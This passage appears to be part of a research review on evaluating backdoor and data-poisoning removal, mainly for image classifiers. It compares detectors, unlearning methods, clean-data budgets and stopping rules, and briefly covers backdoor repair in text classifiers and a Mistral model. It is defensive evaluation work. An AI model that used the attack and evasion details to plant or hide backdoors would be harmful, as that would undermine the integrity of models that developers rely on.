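There is much less research on false alarms. Santana and Cordeiro (2026) list them as untested in their own study. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) examines incomplete, rewritten and watermarked versions of samples that belong in the unlearning set, but not false alarms, which are samples that don't belong there.

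In *Investigating and Evaluating Poison Unlearning under Imperfect Detection*, a master's thesis at California Polytechnic State University, Parikh (2025) tested Potion on standard image-classification benchmarks, using unlearning sets that contained part of the poison together with clean samples. The clean samples, or false alarms, affected both how much the model was damaged and how well the unlearning worked.

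This agrees in direction with the prediction that SSD is sensitive to false alarms, since Potion builds on SSD, but it isn't a full test because the prediction assumed a fixed dampening threshold. With a fixed threshold, false alarms should make SSD dampen too little, because they lower the importance ratio of the backdoor's parameters. Potion may avoid this problem by adjusting its own settings, but its stopping rule creates another one.

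Potion stops when accuracy on the unlearning set, judged by the labels in that set, falls below its threshold. Suppose it has erased the trigger completely and harmed nothing else. About 10% of the poisoned pictures still match their label, because they really show airplanes. If the model classifies all the clean pictures in the set correctly, its accuracy on a set with precision $q$ is

$$0.1\,q + (1-q) = 1 - 0.9\,q$$

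This gives 10% for a pure set, 28% at 80% precision, 55% at 50% and 82% at 20%. With a threshold of 30%, Potion would stop in time in the first two cases. At 50% precision, it would continue after the backdoor was gone, until the model also misclassified about half of the clean pictures in the set.

The two problems should look different in an experiment. SSD with a fixed threshold would leave a working backdoor and good clean accuracy, while Potion would leave a low ASR and a damaged model. The drop from 80% to 20% precision in the nine-cell design is large enough to reveal either problem. REM's second step uses the same kind of stopping rule as Potion, so it may also unlearn too much, though its later training could repair some of the damage.

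Potion's outlier-resistant estimate might give it some protection against false alarms. Detectors tend to flag unusual clean pictures, which models often fit poorly. The poor fit gives these pictures large gradients, so they would distort SSD's average most. But the estimate can't correct the stopping rule or prevent ordinary clean pictures from diluting the evidence about the trigger.

The predicted harm from false alarms under gradient ascent still hasn't been tested separately. ABL lost accuracy with Li and colleagues' larger isolated sets, but a larger set can contain more poison as well as more clean pictures, so this result doesn't settle the question. Each row of the nine-cell design avoids this problem by keeping the poisoned pictures the same.

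The findings on recall and precision suggest that defenders who use SSD or Potion may do better to check the most suspicious pictures by hand and unlearn only the confirmed ones than to unlearn everything a detector flags. Fifty pure examples were enough for SSD in Goel and colleagues' experiments. In the design above, this means choosing the 100 + 0 set over the 500 + 2,000 set. Defenders should still keep the unconfirmed pictures out of any later training, because the missed poison is probably among them.

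### Choosing a reference model

When a search misses some of the poison, the privacy standard of matching a model retrained on the retained data favors methods that leave the backdoor in place. With Aramandla's checkerboard trigger at a 1% poison ratio and an 80% identification rate, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.17% after retraining and 1.89% after SSD. Measured against the retrained model's ASR, SSD would be 97 points off, while the untreated poisoned model would be within four points.

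The same difficulty exists outside security. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found that the influence of samples a model should forget survives when the training data contain similar ones, even if the developer retrains the model from scratch. Poisoned pictures with the same trigger are an extreme case, since the feature they share is the one that activates the backdoor.

Goel and colleagues instead use a model retrained without any of the poisoned samples, whether or not the search found them. They suggest measuring how much of the poison must be identified for a method to reach a fixed share, such as 90%, of this reference's corrected accuracy. If the reference classifies 88% of triggered pictures correctly, the target is 79.2%, and the method's score is the lowest recall at which it reaches that target. The same idea gives a separate score for false alarms, the lowest tolerable precision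 at 100% recall.

Comparing against Goel and colleagues' reference also captures all the accuracy lost to false alarms, because that reference is trained on the clean pictures that the search flagged by mistake. There could be 2,000 such pictures in the nine-cell design. A model retrained on the retained data is trained without them, so using it as the standard would hide part of the loss. Their reference also doesn't depend on the unlearning set, so one reference per random seed serves all nine cells.

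An experimenter can build the reference by deleting the poisoned pictures or by restoring their original pixels and labels. The choice should hardly matter with 500 poisoned pictures, but it may with more. Santana and Cordeiro replaced 30% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with arbitrarily labelled pictures from CIFAR-100. A network trained on this mixture reached 95.11% accuracy, while one retrained without the foreign pictures reached 93.77%. The foreign pictures had helped the network learn despite their bad labels, and deleting them left it with less data. At a 10% poison ratio, restoring the originals is safer because the reference then trains on as many pictures as the victim did.

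Retraining on the retained data is still useful for measuring how dangerous the missed poison is. With Aramandla's blended trigger, 100 missed pictures weren't enough to restore the backdoor, so a removal method's success there doesn't show that it can cope with missed poison. Retraining once at each recall level shows which rows of the design test that ability.

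## Replacing assumed identification with real detectors

The nine-cell design controls how many poisoned pictures a search finds and how many clean ones it flags by mistake, but the experimenter picks the pictures in both groups at random. A real detector flags pictures by some criterion, so its misses and false alarms follow a pattern. A removal method that works despite random errors may not work when the errors are systematic.

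### What a random draw gets wrong

Which clean pictures a detector flags by mistake depends on how it works. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) sorts detectors into three groups. Activation-based detectors look for pictures that produce unusual responses inside the network. Input-based detectors alter a picture and check whether the prediction changes. Loss-based detectors check how easily the model learned each picture. An activation-based detector should therefore tend to flag clean pictures that are atypical of their class, and a loss-based detector should tend to flag the clean pictures that the model learned most easily.

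Li encountered the second problem with a detector that flags any picture a small network classifies with high confidence. In the German traffic sign dataset, clean pictures were almost as easy to learn as poisoned ones. The detector flagged more clean pictures and missed more poisoned ones than on the other datasets, and the ISSBA attack still had an ASR of 100% after treatment.

False alarms can also be concentrated in one class. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) explains that many detectors first work out which classes the attacker may be targeting, then search only the pictures with those labels. This reduces false alarms, but the rest all come from the suspected classes, and gradient ascent on them may lower the ASR just by teaching the model to avoid a label.

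Which poisoned pictures a detector finds can matter a great deal. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested its detector, Delta-Influence, on the Witches' Brew attack, which isn't strictly a backdoor because it makes the model misclassify a chosen test picture that carries no trigger. On CIFAR-10, the detector found only 19.4% of the 500 poisoned pictures, but retraining without the flagged set stopped the attack completely. Retraining without the other 80.6% of the poisoned pictures left the attack's success rate at 100%. A random draw of 80.6% would have included about 78 of the 97 poisoned pictures that the detector found, so removing it might well have weakened the attack.

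However, the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean pictures (a precision of 3.3%), while the other set contained none. Losing clean pictures that resemble the target could explain part of the result, and deleting only the 97 poisoned pictures would show how much.

A random mix also misrepresents how recall and precision are related. A detector gives each picture a score, and moving the threshold usually improves one measure and worsens the other. Li tried three thresholds against a BadNets trigger on 10% of CIFAR-10. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 lowered recall only from 95.7% to 92.7% but cut the share of clean pictures flagged from 11.5% to 0.55%, so precision rose from 48% to 95%. In a fixed-size mix, recall and precision always fall together, which imitates a worse detector rather than a different threshold.

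### The same detector on different attacks

Qi and colleagues measured the recall of eight detectors against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, with three runs each. The table shows the average recall, in per cent, of four of the detectors.

| Attack | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | STRIP | Confusion Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blend | 65.6 | 91.8 | 14.0 | 100 |
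| Dynamic | 0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| WaNet | 94.8 | 87.2 | 4.3 | 96.5 |
| Adap-Patch | 0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 96.0 |

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures are activation-based, and STRIP is input-based. Confusion Training, the researchers' own method, trains a model on the suspect data and deliberately mislabelled clean pictures. The model can then learn little except the trigger, so the pictures it still fits are probably poisoned. The Dynamic and WaNet attacks vary the trigger from picture to picture, and Adap-Patch is designed to evade activation-based detectors.

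Assuming 80% identification for every attack would greatly overstate STRIP's performance on WaNet and understate it on BadNets. Even measured averages can mislead. Activation Clustering's recall on Blend averaged 65.6% with a standard deviation of 46.4, which fits two runs near 98% and one at zero. The ASR after retraining averaged 31.2%, which fits two runs near 2% and one near 90%. A synthetic set with 65.6% recall probably wouldn't match any of the actual runs.

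Borrowing recall figures from another paper is also risky. *RPP* (2026) reports that Activation Clustering has a recall of 23.1% on WaNet and 91.7% on Adap-Patch, almost the reverse of the figures above. Differences in poison ratio, training or detector settings could explain this. Qi and colleagues used the lowest poison ratio at which each attack still worked well, and note that the activations of clean and poisoned images are harder to separate when poison is rare.

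### When random sampling is realistic

Drawing the known poison at random suits the random audit that Goel and colleagues describe. Careful checks produce few false alarms, so the pure subset at a low recall models such an audit well.

The same paper mentions other ways developers learn of poison, including automated defences and tip-offs, and the assumption fits these less well. A tip-off about one website might expose every poisoned picture from that site and none from elsewhere. If the attacker used a different trigger on each site, developers would learn nothing about the other samples from the known ones.

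The fixed-size mix at an 80% rate doesn't resemble the output of an audit or a detector. An audit wouldn't produce 1,000 false alarms, and a detector wouldn't choose its pictures at random.

Newatia and colleagues still describe the known poison by a single fraction and state that removal gets harder as this fraction falls. That is reasonable when the known poison is a random sample, but the Witches' Brew result shows that it can be wrong when a detector selects the samples.

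### Other methods with ABL's isolated set

Li and colleagues used real detector output when they compared ABL with ten alternatives. They gave the alternatives the 500 pictures that ABL had isolated from CIFAR-10, in which 5,000 pictures carried a BadNets trigger. All ten left an ASR above 99.9%, compared with 3.04% for ABL.

ABL's removal step beats all ten alternatives by a wide margin here, but the alternatives train on the other 49,500 pictures as if they were clean, and about 4,500 of those carry the trigger. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that this leftover poison may explain the gap.

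The experiment therefore tests the fit between detector and removal method more than the methods themselves. ABL's detector produces a small, very pure set, which is all that ABL's removal step needs. That set suits retraining poorly, because retraining needs high recall and can tolerate false alarms. Retraining did far better when the researchers isolated 20% of the data.

A random draw of 500 poisoned pictures would almost certainly have given the same result, because the ten alternatives would still have trained on the other 4,500. The detector's low recall is enough to explain the failures.

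Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping ABL's removal step and changing the detector. A detector based on loss flooding, a training technique that stops the loss from reaching zero, worked about as well as ABL's own isolation step on four attacks. Another selected the pictures that a model trained with softened labels classified most confidently, and left much higher ASRs on three of the four. ABL's success thus also depends on its detector. Without the loss threshold, only 26% of the isolated CIFAR-10 pictures were poisoned (130 of 500).

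### Six detectors and five removal methods

Li, Li and colleagues ran a broader comparison with ResNet-18 networks, testing three attacks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attacks were BadNets, Witches' Brew and a trigger hidden in the picture's frequencies. Their detector starts from one misclassified test picture and estimates how much each training picture contributed to the mistake. It then changes the test picture and its label, and flags the training pictures whose influence drops sharply. Two of the five rival detectors, EK-FAC and TRAK, also estimate influence but lack this second step.

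The table gives results for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. The last column is a rough calculation from recall and precision.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 88.3% | 3.6% | 11,800 |
| Activation Clustering | 94.9% | 2.2% | 21,100 |
| Frequency detector | 72.3% | 8.0% | 4,200 |
| TRAK | 93.6% | 1.9% | 24,200 |
| EK-FAC | 67.1% | 2.8% | 11,600 |
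| Delta-Influence | 99.1% | 17.6% | 2,300 |

None of these sets resembles a fixed-size mix, which would contain about five clean pictures at 99.1% recall. High recall alone does not show that a detector works. Against Witches' Brew, TRAK had a recall of 49.8% and a precision of 1.0%, which is what flagging half of the dataset at random would give.

The researchers first retrained the models without the pictures each detector flagged, and counted a success if the attack then worked less than 5% of the time. Delta-Influence succeeded in all six cases, and Activation Clustering and EK-FAC in three each. The researchers then replaced retraining with Scrub, which unlearns the flagged pictures. Delta-Influence again succeeded in all six cases, with a small loss of accuracy. With Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering or EK-FAC, Scrub left models that performed like untrained networks. With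 the frequency detector, Scrub kept the models usable but never removed the poison.

Activation Clustering therefore worked well enough with retraining in half of the cases but was useless with Scrub. This supports the prediction that false alarms harm methods that unlearn the flagged pictures more than methods that only discard them.

But false alarms can hurt retraining too. On Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs, EK-FAC and Delta-Influence both found at least 99% of the BadNets poison from one misclassified picture. EK-FAC's precision was 22.1%, so retraining lost about 3,000 clean pictures, and the retrained model had an accuracy of 68.7%. Delta-Influence's precision was 49.0%, so retraining lost about 900 clean pictures, and accuracy was 79.7%. The earlier prediction of "slightly less training data" holds only while false alarms are a small part of the dataset.

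The researchers tested all five removal methods only on the sets their own detector produced. Retraining and Catastrophic Forgetting did best. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) and Scrub removed the poison but lost accuracy, and Bad Teacher failed.

This almost reverses Goel and colleagues' ranking, in which SSD was the only method that worked on CIFAR-10 at low recall and retraining failed even with 80% of the poison known. The two studies share code and training procedures for the removal methods. The difference in recall explains most of the reversal, since retraining works when a detector finds nearly all the poison. The researchers attribute SSD's loss of accuracy to false alarms, but this is less certain because SSD lost almost 9 points in Goel and colleagues' tests without any false alarms.

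### Recall doesn't determine the result

Qi and colleagues retrained a model after running each of their detectors, which fills in a full set of detectors for one removal method. Some of the results look surprising next to the recall figures:

| Attack | Detector | Recall | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | Spectral Signatures | 91.8% | 7.3% |
| Blend | Frequency detector | 90.7% | 33.7% |
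| Adap-Patch | SPECTRE | 77.8% | 1.1% |
| Adap-Patch | Frequency detector | 65.3% | 98.5% |
| Trojan | Activation Clustering | 0% | 1.7% |

The researchers count a detector as successful if its recall is above 80%, and a defence as successful if the ASR falls below 20%. By these standards, the frequency detector succeeds on Blend, but the defence built on it fails. SPECTRE fails as a detector on Adap-Patch, but the defence built on it succeeds.

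On Blend, two detectors with nearly equal recall led to very different ASRs. The poisoned pictures that the frequency detector missed may have been more influential. Spectral Signatures also flagged about five times as many clean pictures, and if these came from the target class, removing them could have lowered the ASR. On Adap-Patch, the attack may need a minimum number of poisoned pictures that lies between the numbers the two detectors left behind. Retraining after removing randomly drawn pictures, with recall and precision matched to each detector, would help separate these explanations.

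The last row must contain an error, probably a misprint in either the recall or the ASR, because retraining on data that still contains all the poison can't remove the backdoor. Readers can spot this only because the paper reports both values.

### Synthetic and real sets side by side

Li's study of vision transformers comes closest to a direct comparison. The removal method trains on unflagged pictures and performs gradient ascent on flagged ones in turn. Li ran it with hand-made unlearning sets and with the output of its own detector. These are the results for a BadNets trigger at a 10% poison ratio, with the detector's precision calculated from its published flagging rates:

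| Dataset | Unlearning set | Recall | Precision | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hand-made | 90% | 100% | 0.88% | 97.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hand-made | 100% | 50% | 0.67% | 97.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Detector | 95.0% | 65% | 0.96% | 98.19% |
| TinyImageNet | Hand-made | 90% | 100% | 0.00% | 63.43% |
| TinyImageNet | Hand-made | 100% | 50% | 0.00% | 37.18% |
| TinyImageNet | Detector | 87.4% | 98% | 0.12% | 66.35% |

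The synthetic sets predicted the real results well, but this was an easy test. On CIFAR-10, false alarms did no visible harm, whether they came from the synthetic set or the detector. When Li used a deeper network as the detector, it flagged more clean pictures and clean accuracy fell to 56.09%, so the agreement may not extend to worse detectors. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, false alarms were very damaging, but the detector produced almost none. The traffic signs, on which the detector performed poorly, would have been a better test, but Li made no synthetic sets for them.

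Newer work doesn't always report enough for such a comparison. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) repair text classifiers using a clustering detector called CUBE. They estimate the trigger from the flagged texts, insert it into clean ones and train the model to give the same answer with and without it. They say they measured neither recall nor precision and didn't test the method with the true poisoned samples, so their results cover only the pipeline as a whole.

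This matters most where the method fails. Against an attack that rewrites sentences into a rare grammatical form, the method left one Mistral model with an attack success rate of 69.07%. The detector may have led to the wrong grammatical pattern, or the repair step may have been too weak. Running the repair step once with the correct pattern would show which of these caused the failure.

Together, these studies cover only parts of a full grid:

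| Study | Detectors and removal methods combined | Detection figures |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (ABL) | 1 detector with 11 methods, 3 detectors with 1 method | Precision |
| Li, Li and colleagues (Delta-Influence) | 6 detectors with 2 methods, 1 detector with 5 methods | Recall and precision |
| Qi and colleagues | 8 detectors with retraining | Recall and false-positive rate |
| Li | 1 detector with 1 method, plus hand-made sets | Recall and false-positive rate |
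| Chapagain and colleagues | 1 detector with their own method | None |

### Building the full grid

A full grid gives every detector's output to every removal method. It can be small if the detectors differ enough:

1. Choose one detector from each of the three groups, since detectors of the same kind are likely to make similar mistakes.
2. Fix each detector's threshold without using the true poison labels, which a defender wouldn't have.
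3. Run each detector on each victim model. Record recall, precision, the size of the flagged set and how many false alarms fall in each class. Report individual runs as well as averages.
4. Give every removal method the same flagged set and the same retained data.
5. For each flagged set, make a random copy with the same number of poisoned and clean pictures, and run every method on that too.

Three detectors, four removal methods, four attacks and three repetitions require 288 treated models, half of them with random copies. The copies make the results interpretable because each has the same recall, precision and size as the real set, so any consistent difference in outcome must come from which pictures the detector chose.

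Two hybrid sets can then locate the cause of a difference between the real set's results and its copy's. One combines the poisoned pictures the detector caught with random clean ones, and the other combines random poisoned pictures with the clean ones the detector wrongly flagged. The hybrids are worth running only where the difference is larger than the variation between repetitions.

| Real set compared with its random copy | Likely explanation | Check |
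|---|---|---|
| Both leave a high ASR | The method can't cope with this recall or precision | Delete the missed poison from the retained data |
| Real set leaves a higher ASR | The detector missed the most influential poison, or its false alarms hinder removal | Run both hybrids |
| Real set leaves a lower ASR | The detector found the most influential poison, or its false alarms suppress the target class | Run both hybrids and measure accuracy on the target class |
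| Real set costs more clean accuracy | False alarms are concentrated in one class or are hard to replace | Measure accuracy for each class |

The methods may also rank the same on the real sets and their copies but differently at an assumed 80% rate. The difference then comes from the detector's recall and precision, which differ from those the study assumed, and not from which pictures it chose. A synthetic comparison at the measured values would give the right order.

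## Matching clean data, tuning and stopping rules

Giving every method the same flagged set makes the comparison fair only among methods that use one. Fine-tuning, NAD, ANP and I-BAU need trusted clean images instead, so an experimenter comparing both kinds of method must decide how much clean data is equivalent to a given flagged set. Every method also needs settings and a stopping point, and how the experimenter chooses them can determine the ranking.

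### No exchange rate between flagged and clean pictures

Aramandla tested poison-using methods at identification rates from 100% to 20% and clean-only methods with 100 to 3,000 clean pictures, and put the charts side by side. There is no basis for matching an 80% identification rate with 1,000 clean pictures, and the winner depends on which settings are paired. At the 10% poison ratio, SSD with perfect identification left an average ASR of 8.9%, which is better than ANP with 100 clean pictures (13.6%) but worse than ANP with 1,000 (6.5%).

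A company that downloaded a finished model without its training data can still collect clean data by photographing and labeling 1,000 new objects, but it can't identify which training examples were poisoned.

Only hand inspection allows the effort of finding clean and poisoned pictures to be measured in the same unit, the number of pictures checked. Suppose a developer checks random pictures from a training set of 50,000 until they have found 1,000 clean ones. At a 10% poison ratio, this takes about 1,111 checks and also uncovers about 111 poisoned pictures. At a 1% ratio, it takes about 1,010 checks and uncovers about 10. In both cases, the poisoned pictures found form a pure subset with a recall of about 2%. Reaching 80% recall by inspection would take 40,000 checks. A study that compares methods given 80% of the poisoned pictures with methods given 1,000 clean ones therefore allows the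 first group 36 times as much inspection at the 10% ratio, unless it assumes that a detector finds the poisoned pictures without hand inspection.

### Two workable matches

One solution is to give every method the same access, such as the model, the training data, one flagged set and 1,000 trusted clean pictures, and let each method use what it can. The resulting ranking is useful to a defender who has all of these. A method may need changes to benefit from the extra material. For example, PSS could relearn on the trusted pictures instead of its own selection. The study should then name the variant it tested.

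The other solution is a separate table for each kind of access:

| What the defender has | Methods | What the experimenter holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and a flagged set | Remove and retrain, SSD, ABL without extra clean data | Flagged set and retained data |
| The same, plus trusted clean pictures | PSS with trusted relearning, ABL with clean fine-tuning | Flagged set, retained data and clean pictures |
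| A finished model and trusted clean pictures | Fine-tuning, NAD, ANP, I-BAU | Clean pictures |
| A finished model only | Channel Lipschitz Pruning | Nothing further |

Ranks then apply only within a table, but readers can still see what the best method achieved with each set of resources. They need this information to choose between a detector and a labelling budget.

Sorting methods this way requires reading the code, because some use more than their descriptions suggest. ABL appears in two rows because Aramandla's version includes clean fine-tuning, a step the thesis took from ABL's public code. The results suggest that the "clean dataset" for this step was large. On the frequency and patch triggers, the ABL-treated models were more accurate than the victim models in all 16 settings, by 0.9 to 4.3 points. Gradient ascent on flagged pictures can't explain this gain, and none of the clean-only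 methods exceeded the victims' accuracy on these triggers with 3,000 clean pictures, so ABL probably trained on many more.

If those pictures were verified, ABL had more clean data than any of the clean-only methods. If they were the retained data, they included poisoned pictures that had been missed. Either way, part of ABL's high accuracy comes from a fine-tuning step that the other poison-using methods lacked. An experimenter can measure the step's contribution by running it alone, and can remove ABL's advantage by applying the step to every method in the table.

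### How much the clean-data budget matters

A single method gives very different results with different amounts of clean data. Xu and colleagues ran fine-pruning, which deletes inactive neurons and then fine-tunes the network, on never-poisoned counterparts of backdoored models. It lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with 100%. They conclude that accuracy losses aren't comparable when papers don't report how much clean data they used. The 100% setting isn't realistic, since a defender with a full set of trusted training data could train a new model. Still, the 3.5-point difference is larger than many of the differences between methods in published rankings.

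The budget can also change how the methods rank. The table shows clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent, averaged over Aramandla's four triggers at a 10% poison ratio. The victims' clean accuracy averaged 89.4%.

| Method | 100 clean pictures | 1,000 clean pictures | 3,000 clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 81.3 / 68.4 | 83.2 / 35.7 | 82.5 / 20.6 |
| NAD | 68.1 / 23.0 | 80.6 / 19.3 | 85.3 / 9.1 |
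| ANP | 77.8 / 13.6 | 86.3 / 6.5 | 88.2 / 6.6 |

With 100 pictures, fine-tuning had the highest accuracy of the three methods and NAD had the lowest, 13 points behind. With 3,000 pictures, fine-tuning had the lowest accuracy. Its result with 100 pictures is only weak evidence in its favour, because on some triggers it hardly changed the model. With the blended trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 99.97% after fine-tuning.

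Zeng and colleagues saw a sharper change with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger. Its ASR was 6.53% with 2,500 clean pictures, slightly lower than I-BAU's 6.96%, but rose to 25.66% with 500 pictures and 99.92% with 100. The two methods would therefore look about equally effective in a comparison that used 2,500 pictures, but only I-BAU would remove the backdoor in one that used 100.

Part of the effect may come from the amount of training, since a smaller clean set, like a smaller unlearning set, means fewer steps per epoch. Aramandla's standard schedule had 20 epochs and cut the learning rate to a tenth of its initial value at epoch eight. With a batch size of 128, a run on 100 images would take only about eight steps at the full rate, which could explain why fine-tuning left some models almost unchanged. Rerunning the smallest clean set for as many steps as the largest would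 separate the effect of having less data from that of training less.

A set of 100 clean pictures has ten per class on CIFAR-10, one on CIFAR-100 and about two on the German traffic sign dataset, which has 43 classes, so a paper should give the number per class as well as the total.

### Where the clean pictures come from

Clean sets of the same size can differ in how useful they are for backdoor removal. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* that Wei and colleagues showed removal can work much better or worse depending on the source and distribution of the defender's clean data. Yet most experiments use a convenient source. For CIFAR-10, for example, Zeng and colleagues took 5,000 pictures that the victim model hadn't been trained on and tested the treated models on another 5,000 from the same source, so the clean set was free of poison and had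 the same kinds of pictures as the test set.

A real defender may have to build the clean set by photographing new objects or collecting pictures from the web. Fine-tuning on these pictures could shift the model towards their style and lower its accuracy on the original kind of picture, even if every label is correct. Drawing the clean set from the retained data avoids this shift but can bring in undetected poisoned pictures, to which I-BAU is especially sensitive.

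A comparison should state where the clean data came from, check that it doesn't overlap with the test set, and give the same sample to every method that uses only clean data. If the results are meant for defenders who lack the original data, one extra run with images from another source is more useful than testing another clean-set size.

### Stopping when the test ASR is low

Aramandla let fine-tuning and retraining run until the ASR was low or they reached a maximum number of epochs, and ABL alternated between unlearning and testing until the results were satisfactory. No defender can follow such a rule exactly, because measuring the ASR requires test pictures with the trigger on them, and anyone who could produce those would already know the trigger.

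The problem is worst for clean-only methods. A defender with flagged pictures can roughly estimate the ASR by checking how many of them still get the attacker's label, but a defender with only clean pictures can't. Stopping fine-tuning when the test ASR is low therefore gives a clean-only method information about the trigger, which only methods that use flagged pictures are supposed to have.

Pruning raises the same issue, because ANP needs a threshold below which it removes neurons. BackdoorBench's version picks the threshold with the lowest ASR on the test set among those that reduce the model's accuracy by at most 10%. Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that never uses the ASR, and predicted in writing that the two rules would agree within a point. On never-poisoned twins, however, ANP's accuracy loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points in the BadNets experiments and from 1.78 to 6.79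 points in the WaNet experiments.

This is probably because a defender who can't see the ASR can't pick the mildest pruning that works, and so has to allow a safety margin. A cautious rule, however, can prune too little. In a separate set of 14 backdoored models, Xu and colleagues let ANP prune as much as possible without losing more than two points of accuracy on the defender's own data. Accuracy fell by only 2.0 points, but the average ASR stayed at 51%, and just 3 of the 14 models ended at or below 5%. Pruning a fixed 20% of the neurons removed the backdoor from 5 of 8 models, with a 7.7-point loss of accuracy, and destroyed 2 others. ANP may still be a good method, but its published results depend partly on using the ASR to choose how much to prune, which its users can't do.

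Zeng and colleagues gave I-BAU a different kind of advantage on CIFAR-10. They reported its result at the point where its accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective rival. Comparing methods at equal accuracy is sensible, but they could pick any point in I-BAU's run, while each rival had only one result. For the traffic signs, they ran I-BAU for a fixed 100 rounds, a stopping rule that a defender could copy.

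### Choosing settings from the known poison

Settings matter as much as stopping points. In the same 14 models, Xu and colleagues varied only the learning rate of plain fine-tuning. It cleared none of the backdoors at 0.01, one at 0.02, and all 14 at 0.05, which made it as good as any other method they tested.

A defender needs a way to find good settings without seeing the ASR. Goel and colleagues point out that picking the settings with the best accuracy can leave the backdoor in place, because triggered pictures are a tiny part of all inputs. They also can't assume that the developer knows the true labels of the poisoned pictures. Their rule scores each setting by

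$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{accuracy on validation data}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of } U \text{ whose predicted class changed})$$

where $U$ contains only known poison. A developer could really compute this, which makes it fairer than choosing by test ASR. However, Schoepf and colleagues argue that it aims at the wrong target.

One of their objections is that the rule can give a slightly higher score to a model that can no longer recognise a whole class. About a tenth of the poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10 really show airplanes, and their predicted class changes only if the method damages the model. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 90.5% and a method removes the trigger perfectly. The share of poisoned pictures whose predicted class changes is then 90%, and the score is 90.25. If the method also makes the model unable to recognise airplanes, accuracy falls to about 81.5%, but the changed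 share rises to 100% and the score rises to about 90.7.

Schoepf and colleagues suspect that this flaw caused some of SSD's sharp losses of accuracy in the earlier benchmark. On CIFAR-10, SSD lost 8.94 points on average, which is close to the drop of about nine points expected from losing one class. But on CIFAR-100 it lost 3.25 points, too many to be explained by losing one class, which is worth only one point. Accuracy figures for each class would show whether the suspicion is right.

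Their other main objection concerns contaminated data. If the developer measures accuracy on the retained data, every missed poisoned picture carries the attacker's label. A method that removes the backdoor makes the model disagree with those labels, which lowers its measured accuracy. With 500 poisoned pictures, of which 50 are known, the apparent loss is only about 0.8 points, too little to outweigh a 90-point change in the other half of the score. But at a 10% poison ratio and a 20% identification rate, 8.9% of the retained data is poisoned, and a perfect removal would appear to lower accuracy by about 8 points. A rule that rejects any setting with a loss of more than 5 points would then reject every setting that works. A small trusted validation set avoids the problem, but it counts toward the clean-data budget.

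Potion's search avoids using accuracy on other data at all. For SSD, it works like this:

1. Compute each parameter's importance for the known poison and for the training set. This is the slow part, and it happens only once.
2. Set the threshold $\alpha$ so high that SSD shrinks only the parameters with the most extreme ratios.
3. Measure how many known poisoned pictures the treated model still assigns to the attacker's label.
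4. If this share is above a fifth of its original value, lower the threshold slightly and treat the original model again. Otherwise stop.

The search stops at a fifth instead of zero because of the real airplanes. The search relies on the observation that serious damage begins only after the trigger is gone, so the sudden drop in accuracy on the known poison marks the right moment to stop.

Schoepf and colleagues also combined this search with ordinary SSD. Compared with Goel and colleagues' procedure, the search raised the share of poison healed from 83.41% to 87.52% and cut the loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 3.76 points. The removal method was the same, so the entire difference comes from how the researchers chose its settings. The search accounts for about four of the ten points by which Potion beats SSD on poison healed, and the different importance estimate accounts for the other six.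 The results varied widely between experimental conditions, and the search didn't help SSD when only one poisoned picture was known.

The search also needs a very pure unlearning set, because false alarms keep many labels matching after the trigger is gone. With the stopping point at a fifth, even 80% precision is too low, and the search would continue and damage the model.

### Why two studies disagree about I-BAU

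Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU works with 100 clean pictures. Aramandla found it highly unstable. The claim about 100 pictures rests on one trigger, a watermark, on which I-BAU lowered the ASR from 99.96% to 4.00% and accuracy from 84.92% to 76.9%. The thesis reports 40 runs of I-BAU, covering eight victims and five clean-data budgets:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Exploding gradients | 12 |
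| Usable model, but ASR above 80% | 15 |
| ASR of about 45% | 2 |
| ASR below 10% and accuracy above 78% | 9 |
| ASR below 5% and accuracy below 30% | 2 |

Exploding gradients are updates that grow until the network's parameters become meaningless, often because the steps are too large. Aramandla adjusted I-BAU's settings in a few experiments but reported most explosions without further tuning, explaining that the aim was to understand the methods rather than to get the best results from them. Aramandla tuned NAD and SSD more than I-BAU.

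The pattern of the explosions also suggests a tuning problem. There was one explosion with 100 clean pictures, two each with 250 and 500, four with 1,000 and three with 3,000. More clean data shouldn't make a removal method worse, but it adds steps to each epoch, which gives the updates more chances to explode. The code may also have contributed, since Aramandla rewrote the methods from scratch.

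I-BAU worked with 100 pictures in one of the eight cases, the patch trigger at a 10% poison ratio. The ASR fell to 3.85% and accuracy hardly changed, a better result than in the original paper. In BackdoorBench, Xu and colleagues found that I-BAU with a 5% clean-data budget removed a BadNets backdoor in all 11 runs, although the resulting accuracy varied a lot from run to run. These results make it unlikely that I-BAU is ineffective in general, but they don't show that it works reliably with 100 pictures, because only one of the successes outside the original paper used so few.

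NAD's results differ in the opposite direction. With 100 clean images, its accuracy was 36.14% in the test by Zeng and colleagues and between 50% and 81% in Aramandla's. Each method did better in the study whose author had more reason to get it working, but the networks and attacks also differed, so tuning isn't the only possible explanation.

Before ranking a method, an experimenter can check the code and settings by reproducing one result from the method's original paper with the original network and attack. If the reproduction fails, the code or settings are probably wrong, and later failures are little evidence about the method itself.

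### A tuning protocol

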